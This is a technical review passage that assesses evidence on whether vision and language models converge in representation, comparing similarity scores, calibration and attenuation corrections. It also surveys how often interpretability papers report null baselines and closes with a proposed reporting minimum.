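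They calibrated the best score over all layer pairs and measured how strongly it correlated with the ranking of language models by capability.

| Score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

Procrustes measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the rotation that best aligns them. CKNNA is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are neighbours in both models. The trend in SVCCA also disappeared. A version of CKA that weights only very close inputs showed no alignment after calibration, which suggests that the models match in which inputs are neighbours but not in how close they are.

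Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared neighbourhoods. They call this a refinement because identical geometries always have identical neighbourhoods, while the reverse need not hold. A comparison of language models with video models gave a similar pattern, in which CKA showed no trend with capability but mKNN rose with it for the two largest video models.

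Gröger and colleagues write that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size, but a correlation of 0.45 remains. If the 204 pairs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would be about 0.33 to 0.55, which would be clear evidence of a trend. However, the pairs involve only 12 language models. With 12 independent observations, the interval would be about −0.17 to 0.81, so the data are compatible with either no trend or a strong one. The correlation also measures how consistently the score rises, not how steeply. We can conclude that most of the apparent evidence for growing global similarity depended on uncorrected scores, but not that global similarity has stopped growing.

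### Whether calibration removed a real trend

Shi and colleagues objected that calibrating the best layer pair makes the threshold follow the highest chance level anywhere in the search. To test this, they measured each family's trend as the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Trend in the best CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
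| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the best score, and calibration removed or reversed the trend. In Pythia, the best score rose by 0.024 for each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.006, so the trend remained after calibration. Gröger and colleagues used BLOOMZ, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA models, so they might have reached a different conclusion about CKA with Pythia.

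When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. Calibration changed the trend in debiased CKA by at most 0.06. These results are good evidence that the choice of protocol can hide growing global similarity.

These results do not show that similarity grows. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The proposed explanation is also incomplete, because calibrating each layer pair separately before taking the maximum reversed the LLaMA-1 trend as well, contrary to the prediction Shi and colleagues had recorded.

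More worryingly, the middle-layer BLOOMZ trends change sign without a preprocessing step that few readers would notice. Huh and colleagues clip unusually large activations before normalising each vector's length. The trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN with clipping, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Shuffling the inputs can't reveal this problem, which also affects mKNN, the score whose trend had remained after calibration.

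### A million candidates instead of a thousand

Koepke and colleagues asked whether 1,024 images are enough to show anything more than agreement on broad categories. If the set contains only a few cars, both models will have those cars as the nearest neighbours of a car photograph, because nothing closer is available. With a million images, the vision model's nearest neighbours can be cars in the same pose, while the language model's can be captions that name the same make.

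They kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the pool of possible neighbours to 1 million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from LAION, a collection of web images. With 10 neighbours, the score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 in the largest pool, and with one neighbour it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger pools, so a large pool doesn't by itself bring the score close to zero.

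Chance inflation does not contribute to this fall. A score of 0.008 in a pool of 15 million is about 12,000 times the chance level. Koepke and colleagues consider that ratio irrelevant, because identical representations would agree at every level of detail. When they raised the number of neighbours to 1% of the pool, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement in Gröger and colleagues' results is agreement on coarse groupings.

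Shi and colleagues reply that enlarging the pool changes what the score measures. If the number of neighbours stays fixed, those neighbours are closer to the input in a larger pool, so the two models have to agree over shorter distances. They tested this on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. The median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Scores fell much more slowly between vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds. Median scores with 10 and 100 neighbours were within 4% of each other when the neighbours made up the same share of the pool.

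The two accounts are compatible. The low score in a large pool doesn't show that the score on 1,024 images was spurious, because the two scores measure agreement at different distances. But convergence on the same representation requires agreement at short distances too, and two models of the same kind agree much more at those distances than a vision model and a language model do.

Koepke and colleagues also replaced the one-to-one pairing of images and captions by giving each image up to ten more captions, or each caption more images. The mKNN score fell even when they accepted any caption of the right image as a match. They treat this as a flaw in the measure, because the fall may reflect how densely the images and captions are sampled.

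Koepke and colleagues compared the agreement between vision and language models with the agreement between two vision models, using ImageNet photographs with long, machine-written captions. RSA over all images reached only 51 to 58% of the vision-only level, and captions longer than 100 to 250 words did not raise it. They conclude that the models share coarse categories but organise details differently. Their figures here support this conclusion less well than the pool-size results do. Within single classes, such as one breed of dog, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the vision-only level. Between class averages, it was 0.79, which is 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. By this measure, vision and language models come about as close to the vision-only level within classes as between them.

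### Newer language models and better captions

The trend with capability also depends on the candidate pool. With 10 neighbours and a million candidates, better language models no longer had clearly higher scores. The trend returned when the neighbourhood covered 1% of the pool.

Koepke and colleagues then returned to the original 1,024 pairs and extended the list to 55 language models. They fitted a line to the models in the 2024 paper and tested whether it predicted the scores of models that beat Llama-3-70B, the strongest of the originals, on at least one benchmark. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, R² was between −1.75 and −0.58, which means the line predicted the newer models' scores worse than their own average would. R² was 0.30 for HellaSwag and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text, so part of the trend continued there. Excluding models with instruction tuning or further training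 in reasoning did not restore the trend on the knowledge and reasoning tests.

The Wikipedia captions may be partly responsible, because many are short and barely describe the image. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann et al., 2026) compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model, on several sets of 1,024 captioned images. It then correlated the language models' best mKNN scores with their accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

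| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | 95% interval for 21 independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, written by people (DOCCI) | 0.66 | 0.32 to 0.85 |
| The same, shortened to about 10% | 0.59 | 0.21 to 0.81 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| Short and synthetic (CC3M) | 0.26 | −0.19 to 0.62 |

After calibration, the DOCCI correlation was 0.66. It was almost as high with shortened captions, so Herbst and colleagues attribute the stronger trend to how informative the captions are, not to their length. That is plausible, but the approximate intervals calculated here from the correlations overlap so much that the difference between DOCCI and Wikipedia could be sampling variation. Accounting for the dependence between models from the same family would widen the intervals.

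This result and Koepke and colleagues' findings could both hold. Herbst and colleagues fitted one correlation to a mixture of old and new models, including BLOOMZ and the first Llama models. Scores could level off among the strongest models and still correlate with MMLU across the whole mixture. They also used 10 neighbours out of 1,024, so they tested for a trend in coarse agreement. On DOCCI, the score correlated at 0.73 with performance on ARC, a set of science questions, but not significantly with performance on GSM8K, which had risen with the score in the 2024 paper.

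Better captions also raised the scores. The best pairs of vision and language models scored above 0.3 on COCO and DOCCI, higher than CLIP and SigLIP 2, which were trained to match images with text. Pairs of models of the same kind reached about 0.5.

### Relations or distances

Gröger and colleagues treated mKNN as a measure of local similarity and CKA as a measure of global similarity, but the two also differ in that mKNN ignores distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, published in September 2026, separates these two differences by measuring relations and distances separately at both local and global scales.

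To measure global relations, the study uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all inputs with the smallest total length. With 1,024 inputs, each tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links two models have in common. On the same 204 model pairs as before, this score tended to rise with capability after calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968. The study concludes that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods.

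To bring in distances, the study gives each shared neighbour or link a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X-\log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

d_X and d_Y are the lengths of the same link in the two models, each divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances. A smaller τ requires closer agreement between them.

| τ | Share of the neighbour score that remains | Share of the tree score that remains |
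|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Any mismatch lowers the weight, so the scores must fall as τ shrinks. The percentages for neighbours are almost exactly what would result if mismatches in log distance followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.16. Shared neighbours would then typically differ in distance by 10 to 20%, while τ = 0.01 requires agreement to within about 1%. Whether a difference of that size counts as disagreement depends on how much distances vary overall, and in high-dimensional data they often vary little. The scores' rise with capability also flattened as τ shrank, at both scales, which is more informative than the fall itself. Some of the flattening could be noise, since few links keep much weight under the strictest settings.

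In October, Shi and colleagues showed that the spanning tree test is less independent of mKNN than it looks. Every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. If a tree left one out, adding it would close a loop containing a longer link from the same input, and removing the longer link would give a shorter tree. In 136 pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links, so the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with one neighbour, which explains much of the 0.968.

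The links that do not join nearest neighbours still carry some information. Nearest-neighbour links make up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the shared links, so models share the other links roughly three quarters as often as nearest-neighbour links. The overlap in these other links exceeded its shuffled level in 93% of model pairs at the middle layer and in every pair at the last layer. But a claim of global convergence needs this overlap to grow with model size, and Shi and colleagues could not establish that it does.

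They also tested whether vision and language models rank all distances between inputs in the same order and differ only in how they stretch them. If so, a flexible increasing curve should convert one model's distances into the other's much better than a straight line. The curve explained only about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line did. The models therefore differ in which pairs of inputs they place further apart, and rescaling the distances would not remove that difference.

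### Captions that omit information

The corrections so far mostly lower scores or weaken trends. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, corrects an error that makes similarity scores too low. Two people captioning the same scene would choose different details to include. This variation adds noise, which lowers the measured similarity between two models even if they represent the scene itself in the same way. Psychologists have corrected correlations for this effect, called attenuation, for over a century.

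Kutlu treats a model's representation of a caption as the average over all captions of that scene plus a deviation specific to the caption. If B is the covariance of the averages and W the covariance of the deviations, CKA with one caption factorises as

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{observed}}=\mathrm{CKA}^{*}\times A_{\mathrm{image}}\times A_{\mathrm{text}},\qquad A_{\mathrm{text}}=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W\rVert_F}$$

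CKA* is the similarity between the averages, and each factor A is a reliability between 0 and 1. Two captions of the same scene deviate independently, so the covariance between their representations estimates B alone. Kutlu estimates every term with unbiased HSIC, which also removes chance inflation.

Kutlu compared a large DINOv2 model with 16 language models, using layers chosen on separate images. The data were 3,200 COCO images with five captions each and 5,000 video clips from MSR-VTT with 20 captions each.

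| Language model | COCO, one caption | COCO, corrected | MSR-VTT, one caption | MSR-VTT, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.517 | 0.650 | 0.268 | 0.516 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.350 |

MiniLM-L6, a sentence encoder with only 22 million parameters, scores highest with one caption because it represents different captions of a scene more consistently, but it loses the lead after the correction. The corrected values are extrapolations, but direct measurements support them. Averaging all 20 captions (and four sets of video frames) raised Pythia-6.9B's score on MSR-VTT from 0.171 to 0.497. Predictions from only two captions matched the scores for 6, 12 and 18 averaged captions to within 0.004 on average. A similar test on COCO did not reach the precision that Kutlu had set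 in advance.

The correction also changes how CKA varies with model size. In the Pythia models, CKA with one caption fell as size increased, mainly because the larger models were more sensitive to wording. After correction, it rose slightly on COCO and stayed flat on MSR-VTT. In the BLOOM models, CKA on COCO rose with size, but about two thirds of the rise came from higher reliability. A score can therefore rise because larger models depend less on a caption's wording, even if they match the vision model no better.

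Comparisons with models of the same kind need a similar correction. Two language models that read the same caption share its wording as well as the scene it describes. Their median CKA on COCO was 0.574 with the same caption and 0.193 with different captions of the same image. The language-only figures of about 0.5 that Herbst and colleagues report are mKNN scores, but shared wording probably raises them too. After the correction, Pythia-6.9B's 0.672 on COCO almost equalled DINOv2's best match with an image model from another family, 0.679. On MSR-VTT a clear gap remained, 0.546 against 0.684.

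Dividing by a very low reliability can produce meaningless results. In one early layer of a small Pythia model, the correction raised a CKA of 0.004 to 0.919, and Kutlu advises against interpreting such values. The corrected score also reflects similarity to what people typically write about a scene, so it can't measure agreement on details that captions never mention.

### Captions from similar images

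A high CKA might still come from agreement about the general kind of scene, which random shuffling can't rule out. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) instead gave every image a similar caption from a different image, so a skiing photograph received a caption about other skiers. A separate text model decided which captions were similar. The method is an extreme form of shuffling within topics.

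After this re-pairing, which left no original pairs, CKA between a DINOv2 vision model and a RoBERTa text model was 0.66. It was only 0.46 when Weng and colleagues left 80% of the pairs correct and shuffled the other 20% at random. Some of the substituted captions did fit their new images, but two independent annotators both judged an estimated 61% of them wrong. On a sample of the pairs that both judged wrong, CKA kept 90% of its margin over random pairing.

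Near neighbours contribute very little to CKA. Pairs of inputs whose captions were among each other's ten closest made up 1.7% of all pairs but supplied only 0.26% of the score. Swapping the captions of near neighbours barely lowers CKA and can even raise it. In each of three matching problems, more than 120 of the 124,750 possible swaps of two captions raised CKA above its value for the correct pairing, so maximising CKA would not recover that pairing.

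Weng and colleagues also tested 22 models that retrieve images from text and text from images. After the re-pairing, agreement on 50 neighbours kept about three quarters of its margin over random pairing, while the rate of ranking the assigned caption first kept about a tenth. Fifty neighbours is 1% of COCO's 5,000 validation images, the same proportion as in the 2024 protocol. Most of these models learned from matched images and text, so the result is better evidence about what the score can detect than about independently trained models. Even so, a neighbour score at this scale can stay high when the models agree on little more than the kind of scene.

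### Applying the corrections together

Chance inflation, pool size and attenuation affect the two main scores differently, so a correction for one score may be irrelevant to the other.

| | Linear CKA | mKNN with 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Chance inflation | Can be large, and grows with effective dimension | About 0.01 with 1,024 inputs |
| A larger pool | Reduces chance inflation | Demands agreement over shorter distances |
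| One caption per image | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |

A larger pool needs no correction, but it changes the claim an mKNN score can support. Averaging several captions reduces attenuation in both scores.

Attenuation may also account for part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found in large pools, because small differences in wording matter most when many candidates are almost equally close. In Kutlu's data, averaging five captions raised mKNN for Pythia-6.9B on COCO from 0.118 to 0.211, and averaging 20 raised it on MSR-VTT from 0.038 to 0.154. Those pools had 3,200 and 5,000 items, so using 10 neighbours was already a finer test than the 2024 protocol. Better measurement would therefore probably reveal more fine-grained agreement than single captions do. It is unlikely to close the gap completely, since longer captions stopped helping on ImageNet.

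The best-supported conclusion is that separately trained vision and language models group inputs in broadly similar ways. Chance cannot explain this similarity, because with 5,000 clips, debiased CKA between unrelated models would vary by only about 0.0003 around zero, while Kutlu's corrected scores for the models in the table are 0.35 or higher. The loss of CKA's trend after calibration is therefore not evidence that the models lack global similarity.

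The claim that similarity grows with capability is less well supported. The trend in coarse neighbour agreement remains after calibration, but it weakens among recent models on several benchmarks and can reverse when the preprocessing changes. None of the neighbour trends has been corrected for reliability, which accounted for most of the rise in CKA in one model family. The most careful measurements of global similarity show a slight rise on one dataset and none on another.

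Little evidence supports the strong form of the hypothesis, that models are approaching one representation with the same distances and fine detail. On COCO, correcting for omitted information raises the similarity between some vision and language models to near the level found between different vision models. But CKA is barely sensitive to near neighbours, so even a high corrected score doesn't show whether the models agree on fine detail. When researchers tested for that agreement by enlarging the pool or swapping similar captions, they found that most of the measured agreement was coarse.

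## How often published papers report null baselines

For most similarity claims, readers have only the original paper to rely on, so it matters whether that paper gives a chance level. Nobody seems to have counted how often papers do. As of December 2026, six literature searches had found no count of null baselines in papers on CKA, SVCCA, probes or set overlap. Several audits have examined related questions, such as whether papers state their assumptions or whether their code runs. None of these audits measured how common null baselines are, though their figures are easy to misquote as estimates of it.

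### The nearest audits

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined ten hand-picked papers for identification assumptions, the conditions under which an experiment supports a causal claim. For example, copying a component's activations from one prompt into another may change the answer. The change is evidence about that component only if the copying did not switch on some other route to the answer. A single coder rated the papers. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Seven offered no test or sensitivity analysis that could count against their claims.

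Two people then rated 30 papers, and again found no such section. But they saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract has no room for a section on assumptions, so this result was almost certain in advance. The two raters agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions 57% of the time. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, implies that random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 42% of the time:

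$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}=\frac{0.57-0.42}{1-0.42}\approx 0.26$$

Kappa works like a calibrated similarity score, with chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1. A value of 0.26 is low.

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) asked whether the wording of interpretability claims goes beyond what the method can show. They sorted methods and claims into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A probe establishes only an association, so a probing paper that says a model "encodes" a property makes a claim two levels above what its method supports. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, rated 186 claims from 50 papers under human oversight. It rated 53.5% of the 185 claims with a valid score as going beyond their method (95% interval about 44% to 63%).

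When seven language models rated the same claims with identical instructions, the share rated as having a gap ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. The choice of rater therefore mattered more than the sampling of papers. Agreement on whether a claim had a gap was moderate, with a kappa of 0.55. The gap rate also depends on how common verbs are classified. The raters' instructions put "encodes" at the highest level, but the checklist Joshi and colleagues offer to authors classifies "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the gap rate as evidence that findings are untrustworthy. The rate also doesn't measure whether papers report null baselines, since a probing paper without any control has no gap if its only claim is that a property "is decodable".

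The largest audit covers genomics. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning, and one author checked 100 of them, with 98% agreement. In 86% of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the result, and most reported only one to three successful examples. The search terms included "attention mechanism", so some papers may use attention only to build a model. The audit is good evidence of selective reporting in one field, but it did not record whether papers compared their explanations with a null.

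Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an AI agent that checks interpretability research by running the code. Of the 30 research outputs it checked, more than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. Only ten of the 30 were human-written repositories; AI agents had produced the other 20 for the study.

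The scoring was also strict, because an item passed only if the agent passed it in all three runs. If a single run wrongly failed a sound item 10% of the time, this rule would wrongly fail it 27% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. Human experts agreed with the agent on more than 80% of judgements, so many of the failures are probably real. The agent's checklist covers statistical significance and effect size, but the published results do not include a separate failure rate for missing null baselines.

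*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) is a better model for the missing count, although it comes from another field. It recorded whether each paper compared its results with a random predictor. Two authors read every paper independently and then resolved their disagreements.

### Why a search for baselines overcounts them

Searching for phrases such as "shuffled labels" can greatly overstate how often papers report null baselines, because the search mostly finds papers that report them. Suppose that 20% of probing papers report a shuffled-label control, and that the search returns 90% of those papers and 2% of the rest, which mention such controls only when discussing earlier work. About 92% of the results would then report a control, compared with 20% of all probing papers.

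A fair count would draw papers at random from the results of fixed searches that name only the score and the subject, such as "centered kernel alignment" with "language model". It would also need many papers, because small samples give wide ranges. If 10 of 20 papers reported a null baseline, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 27% to 73%. With 50 of 100, it would be 40% to 60%.

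Readers conducting an audit would also have to check appendices, because many papers put their controls there, as Samiei and colleagues, Mishra and colleagues, and Heidari and colleagues do. An audit of abstracts would miss nearly all of these controls.

The 19 papers below, all from 2025 and 2026, are not a fair sample of the field. Fifteen came up in searches that named baselines or controls, and the other four were hand-picked as examples of similarity and overlap claims. The share of them that reports a baseline therefore can't be used to estimate the share in the field. They do show what papers report and how the details affect a reader's conclusions.

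### Similarity and overlap papers

*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) shows why every comparison needs its own null. For agents that play procedurally generated video games, it compares each agent's activations on 1,024 observations from training levels with those on 1,024 from new levels. On one game, CKA was 3.44 times as high for one type of network as for another. Dividing each score by its own average under shuffling reduced the ratio to 1.14, and in three separate training runs it was 1.18, 0.95 and 1.48. Most of the apparent difference came from the networks' participation ratios.

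The paper rejects the comparison anyway, because the two tables contain different inputs. CKA between different training levels at matching time steps was the same as CKA between training levels and new ones, so the score reflected how far the game had progressed.

*Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) trained blocks of a small GPT-2 model to match blocks of a larger one by increasing their CKA. The score was already 0.98 before the small blocks had any training, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers switched to an unbiased estimate. With their batches of 256 examples, isotropic noise of the same widths (768 and 1,280) would score about 0.79 if each example supplies one vector, so chance would not fully explain 0.98. If every token position adds its own columns, noise would score nearly 1. Readers need to know how the activations were laid out to tell which case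 applies.

*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports debiased CKA in its main text and ordinary CKA as a check. Adding noise to the representations or shuffling their pairing destroyed the correspondence between them but still raised ordinary CKA, though not debiased CKA.

A null baseline for one similarity measure can't be used for another. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, debiased CKA between trained and untrained networks was 0.010 to 0.058. Bures similarity was 0.383 for one of the same pairs, and 0.264 to 0.294 even for mismatched inputs. The paper states that its controls have no confidence intervals or permutation p-values.

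The hand-picked papers leave readers to work out more of the baselines themselves. Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for the attention heads that Gemma-9B needs for grammar, arithmetic and word problems, and compared the sets. They judged each set by training a linear classifier on at most five principal components and scoring it on the same examples, in batches of 50. Such a classifier would be about 64% accurate on its training data even with coin-flip labels, so the full model's scores of 0.77 to 0.99 should be compared with about 0.64 rather than 0.5. Their search also concentrates on the most sensitive layers, so the chance level of overlap should be estimated by drawing heads from those layers only.

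*DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) compares layers' weights instead of their activations. Its index summarises each column's highest cosine similarity with any column of the other layer's weight matrix. For one type of weight in Llama-3.1-8B, with 14,336 columns of 4,096 entries, unrelated random columns would give an index of about 0.06. Min and Wang report that layers 7 to 12 are about twice as similar to one another as other layers are, but that ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how close the other layers' index is to 0.06.

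In the tables, "not found" means that the item did not turn up, though it may well be elsewhere in the paper, its appendices or its code.

| Paper | Inputs | Score | Shuffled or random pairing | Untrained network | Search over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samiei and colleagues | Not found | CKA | 1,000 shuffles | Not found | One pair of modules |
| Weng and colleagues | 5,000 images | CKA, neighbour overlap | 256 random pairings in most comparisons | Not found | Not found |
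| *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* | 25,000, or 2,048 for some controls | Debiased CKA and others | Yes | Yes | Not found |
| *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* | 1,024 | Ordinary CKA | Yes, for each comparison | Not found | Not found |
| *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* | Not found | Debiased CKA, mKNN | Yes | Not found | Not found |
| *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* | Batches of 256 | Ordinary, then unbiased CKA | Not found | Yes | Not found |
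| Son and colleagues | Not found | SVCCA, RSA | Random pairing of features | Not found | All tested pairs shown |
| Huang and colleagues | Up to 400 | SVCCA variant | Randomized graphs only | Not found | All heads used |
| Chowdhary and colleagues | Batches of 50 | Overlap of heads | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Min and Wang | None (weights) | Best-match cosine | Not found | Not found | All pairs shown |

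### Probe papers

Probe papers often report a shuffled-label baseline, but it is easy to beat. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained probes to tell which of ten emotions a written description conveys. The best probe was 63.6% accurate on new descriptions, compared with 10.6% for shuffled labels, 54.6% for a classifier that used only word frequencies, and 54.5% for a probe on the model's initial token embeddings. For a claim that the model's later layers add something, the relevant margin is the 9 percentage points over the word-frequency classifier, not the 53 over shuffled labels.

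*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes on 13 language models to classify the evidence each had been given into one of three states. Accuracy was 0.69 to 0.91 with real labels and averaged 0.332 with shuffled ones. Chance accuracy for three equally common classes is 0.333, so the control mainly confirms that no test labels leaked into training. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) makes this point about some of its own controls, which "sit at chance by construction and only verify the wiring".

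That paper probes video models for whether they have seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its more demanding baselines are elapsed time, the model's confidence in its answer, and simple pixel statistics such as brightness and motion. The pixel statistics alone gave an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.66, and the weakest model beat its pixel baseline by 0.16. Before running any model, the researchers also test whether incidental features of the dataset predict the label, and they discard a dataset if one predicts it too well.

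*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses three controls. It shuffles the training labels, trains a probe on the text alone, and replaces each layer's activations with a random projection onto 64 dimensions. The projection tests how much of the result survives with far fewer dimensions, but it isn't a null baseline, because random projections preserve much of the real structure.

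Jiang shuffled whole sequences of labels ten times across three training runs. On a task with nested brackets, the control probes were about 24% accurate, which is the accuracy achievable from sequence position alone.

Three of the papers concern a safety-relevant question, whether language models represent that they are being tested. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) asserts, without a count, that the practice of using control tasks has not spread to probes built by averaging the differences between contrasting prompts. This claim needs some qualification. Heidari and colleagues reported random directions at every layer, drawn afresh for each of ten seeds. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) also used random directions, matched to the trained probe's statistics, as well as classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens.

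Neither paper appears to use shuffled labels, however, and random directions are usually the weaker test. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* uses both baselines and finds that the two differ more in spread than in average. A result many standard deviations above one null could therefore be unremarkable under the other.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* also accounts for its search over layers. The researchers built 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. For each training dataset, they chose the layer with the highest AUROC on one test set, then evaluated the six chosen probes further. The search inflates scores only on that test set.

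The next table has no column for untrained networks, because none turned up in these nine papers.

| Paper | What the probe reads | Shuffled labels | Other baselines | Search over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Encoding to Generation* | Emotion | 10.6% | Word frequencies, embeddings | Not found |
| *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* | Social attribution | Yes | Text alone, random projection | Not found |
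| *Have I Seen Enough?* | Sufficient evidence in a video | Yes, within groups | Time, confidence, pixels | Not found |
| Mishra and colleagues | Correct medical answers | AUROC of 0.488 on average | Word count | Best-layer null in an appendix |
| *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* | Evaluation awareness | Yes | Random directions | Not found |
| Heidari and colleagues | Evaluation awareness | Not found | Random directions | Null shown for every layer |
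| *Knowing Before Answering* | State of the evidence | 0.332 | Not found | Not found |
| Jiang | Counters in synthetic tasks | Whole sequences | Position | Null checked at every layer |
| *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* | Evaluation awareness | Not found | Random directions, prompt length | Layer chosen on one test set |

### When a missing baseline matters

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. It could not assess five of them, four because the papers left out something essential, such as the sample size or the baseline. It concludes that a claim with such an omission "may well be true" but that nobody can check it.

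A missing null baseline matters most when readers can't work out a similarity score's chance level themselves. If a paper reports a debiased CKA of 0.6 on 5,000 inputs, a shuffled baseline would add little, because chance scores barely vary with that many inputs. The same is true of mKNN if the paper gives the numbers of neighbours and inputs. But a reader who sees an ordinary CKA of 0.6 on 500 inputs can't tell whether it is far above chance or below it. Readers can calculate the chance level with Shi and colleagues' formula only if the paper also reports each layer's participation ratio.

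| Score | What a reader needs to work out the chance level |
|---|---|
| Ordinary CKA | Number of inputs, participation ratio of each layer |
| Debiased CKA | Number of inputs, for the scatter around 0 |
| SVCCA | Number of inputs, number of directions kept in each layer |
| mKNN | Number of neighbours, number of inputs |
| Set overlap | Size of each set, number of candidates by layer and type |
| Held-out probe accuracy | Number of test items, class frequencies |

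These figures assume independent inputs and a layer chosen in advance, and they cover only chance.

### Checklists and a minimum to report

Probing researchers have discussed baselines for years. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, described comparisons with the most common label, randomized networks and control tasks. *Excess Separability* (2026), which probes for signs that a model saw a benchmark during training, treats it as settled that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. It requires two controls: a task with random labels, and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

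Researchers can agree that controls are necessary and still disagree about which one to use. Pimentel and colleagues accepted the need for baselines but objected to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Those tasks always give a word such as "love" the same label, even though it can be a noun or a verb in real text. A checklist that required this control would therefore make everyone use a disputed method.

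A paper could satisfy most general checklists while reporting a biased score. For example, the conference checklist in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has an item on error bars or other information about statistical significance, which a paper could satisfy by reporting a CKA of 0.50 ± 0.001 for two tables of noise. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, comes closer to requiring a null baseline. It has an item on baselines and how to interpret results against them, but it does not specify which baseline to use.

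The checklists written for interpretability mostly concern causal language. Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if they fail. Joshi and colleagues' seven items cover the quantity measured, the level of the method, the level of the claim, whether those levels match, the alternatives not ruled out, robustness, and scope. Neither checklist has an item for chance similarity, though an author could list it among the alternatives not ruled out.

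*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for running a method on null baselines, such as random models or scrambled labels, and verifying that its results get worse. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends that papers state their nulls, uncertainty and scope. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The shuffled labels in the emotion study illustrate this risk, because a paper could pass the checklist by reporting only that control.

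"Verify that the results get worse" is also too weak for similarity scores. Ordinary CKA can fall from 0.85 to 0.80 after shuffling, and whether that drop matters depends on the estimator, the spread of the shuffled scores and the number of layers the analyst searched. A paper that makes a similarity, probe or overlap claim should therefore report at least the following:

1. **The data.** Give the number of rows and columns in each table, what a row is, and how many independent groups the rows come from.
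2. **The estimator and its settings.** Depending on the score, these include the version of CKA, the number of directions SVCCA kept, the number of neighbours, or the size of each set and of the pool it came from.
3. **The null.** Say what the analysis shuffled or randomized and what it kept fixed, so that readers can check whether the null fits the claim.
4. **The null's value for each comparison.** Give its average and upper edge in the same units as the result, with the number of shuffles.
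5. **The search.** Give the number of layers, layer pairs or probes tried, and say whether the null repeated the search or separate data determined the choice.
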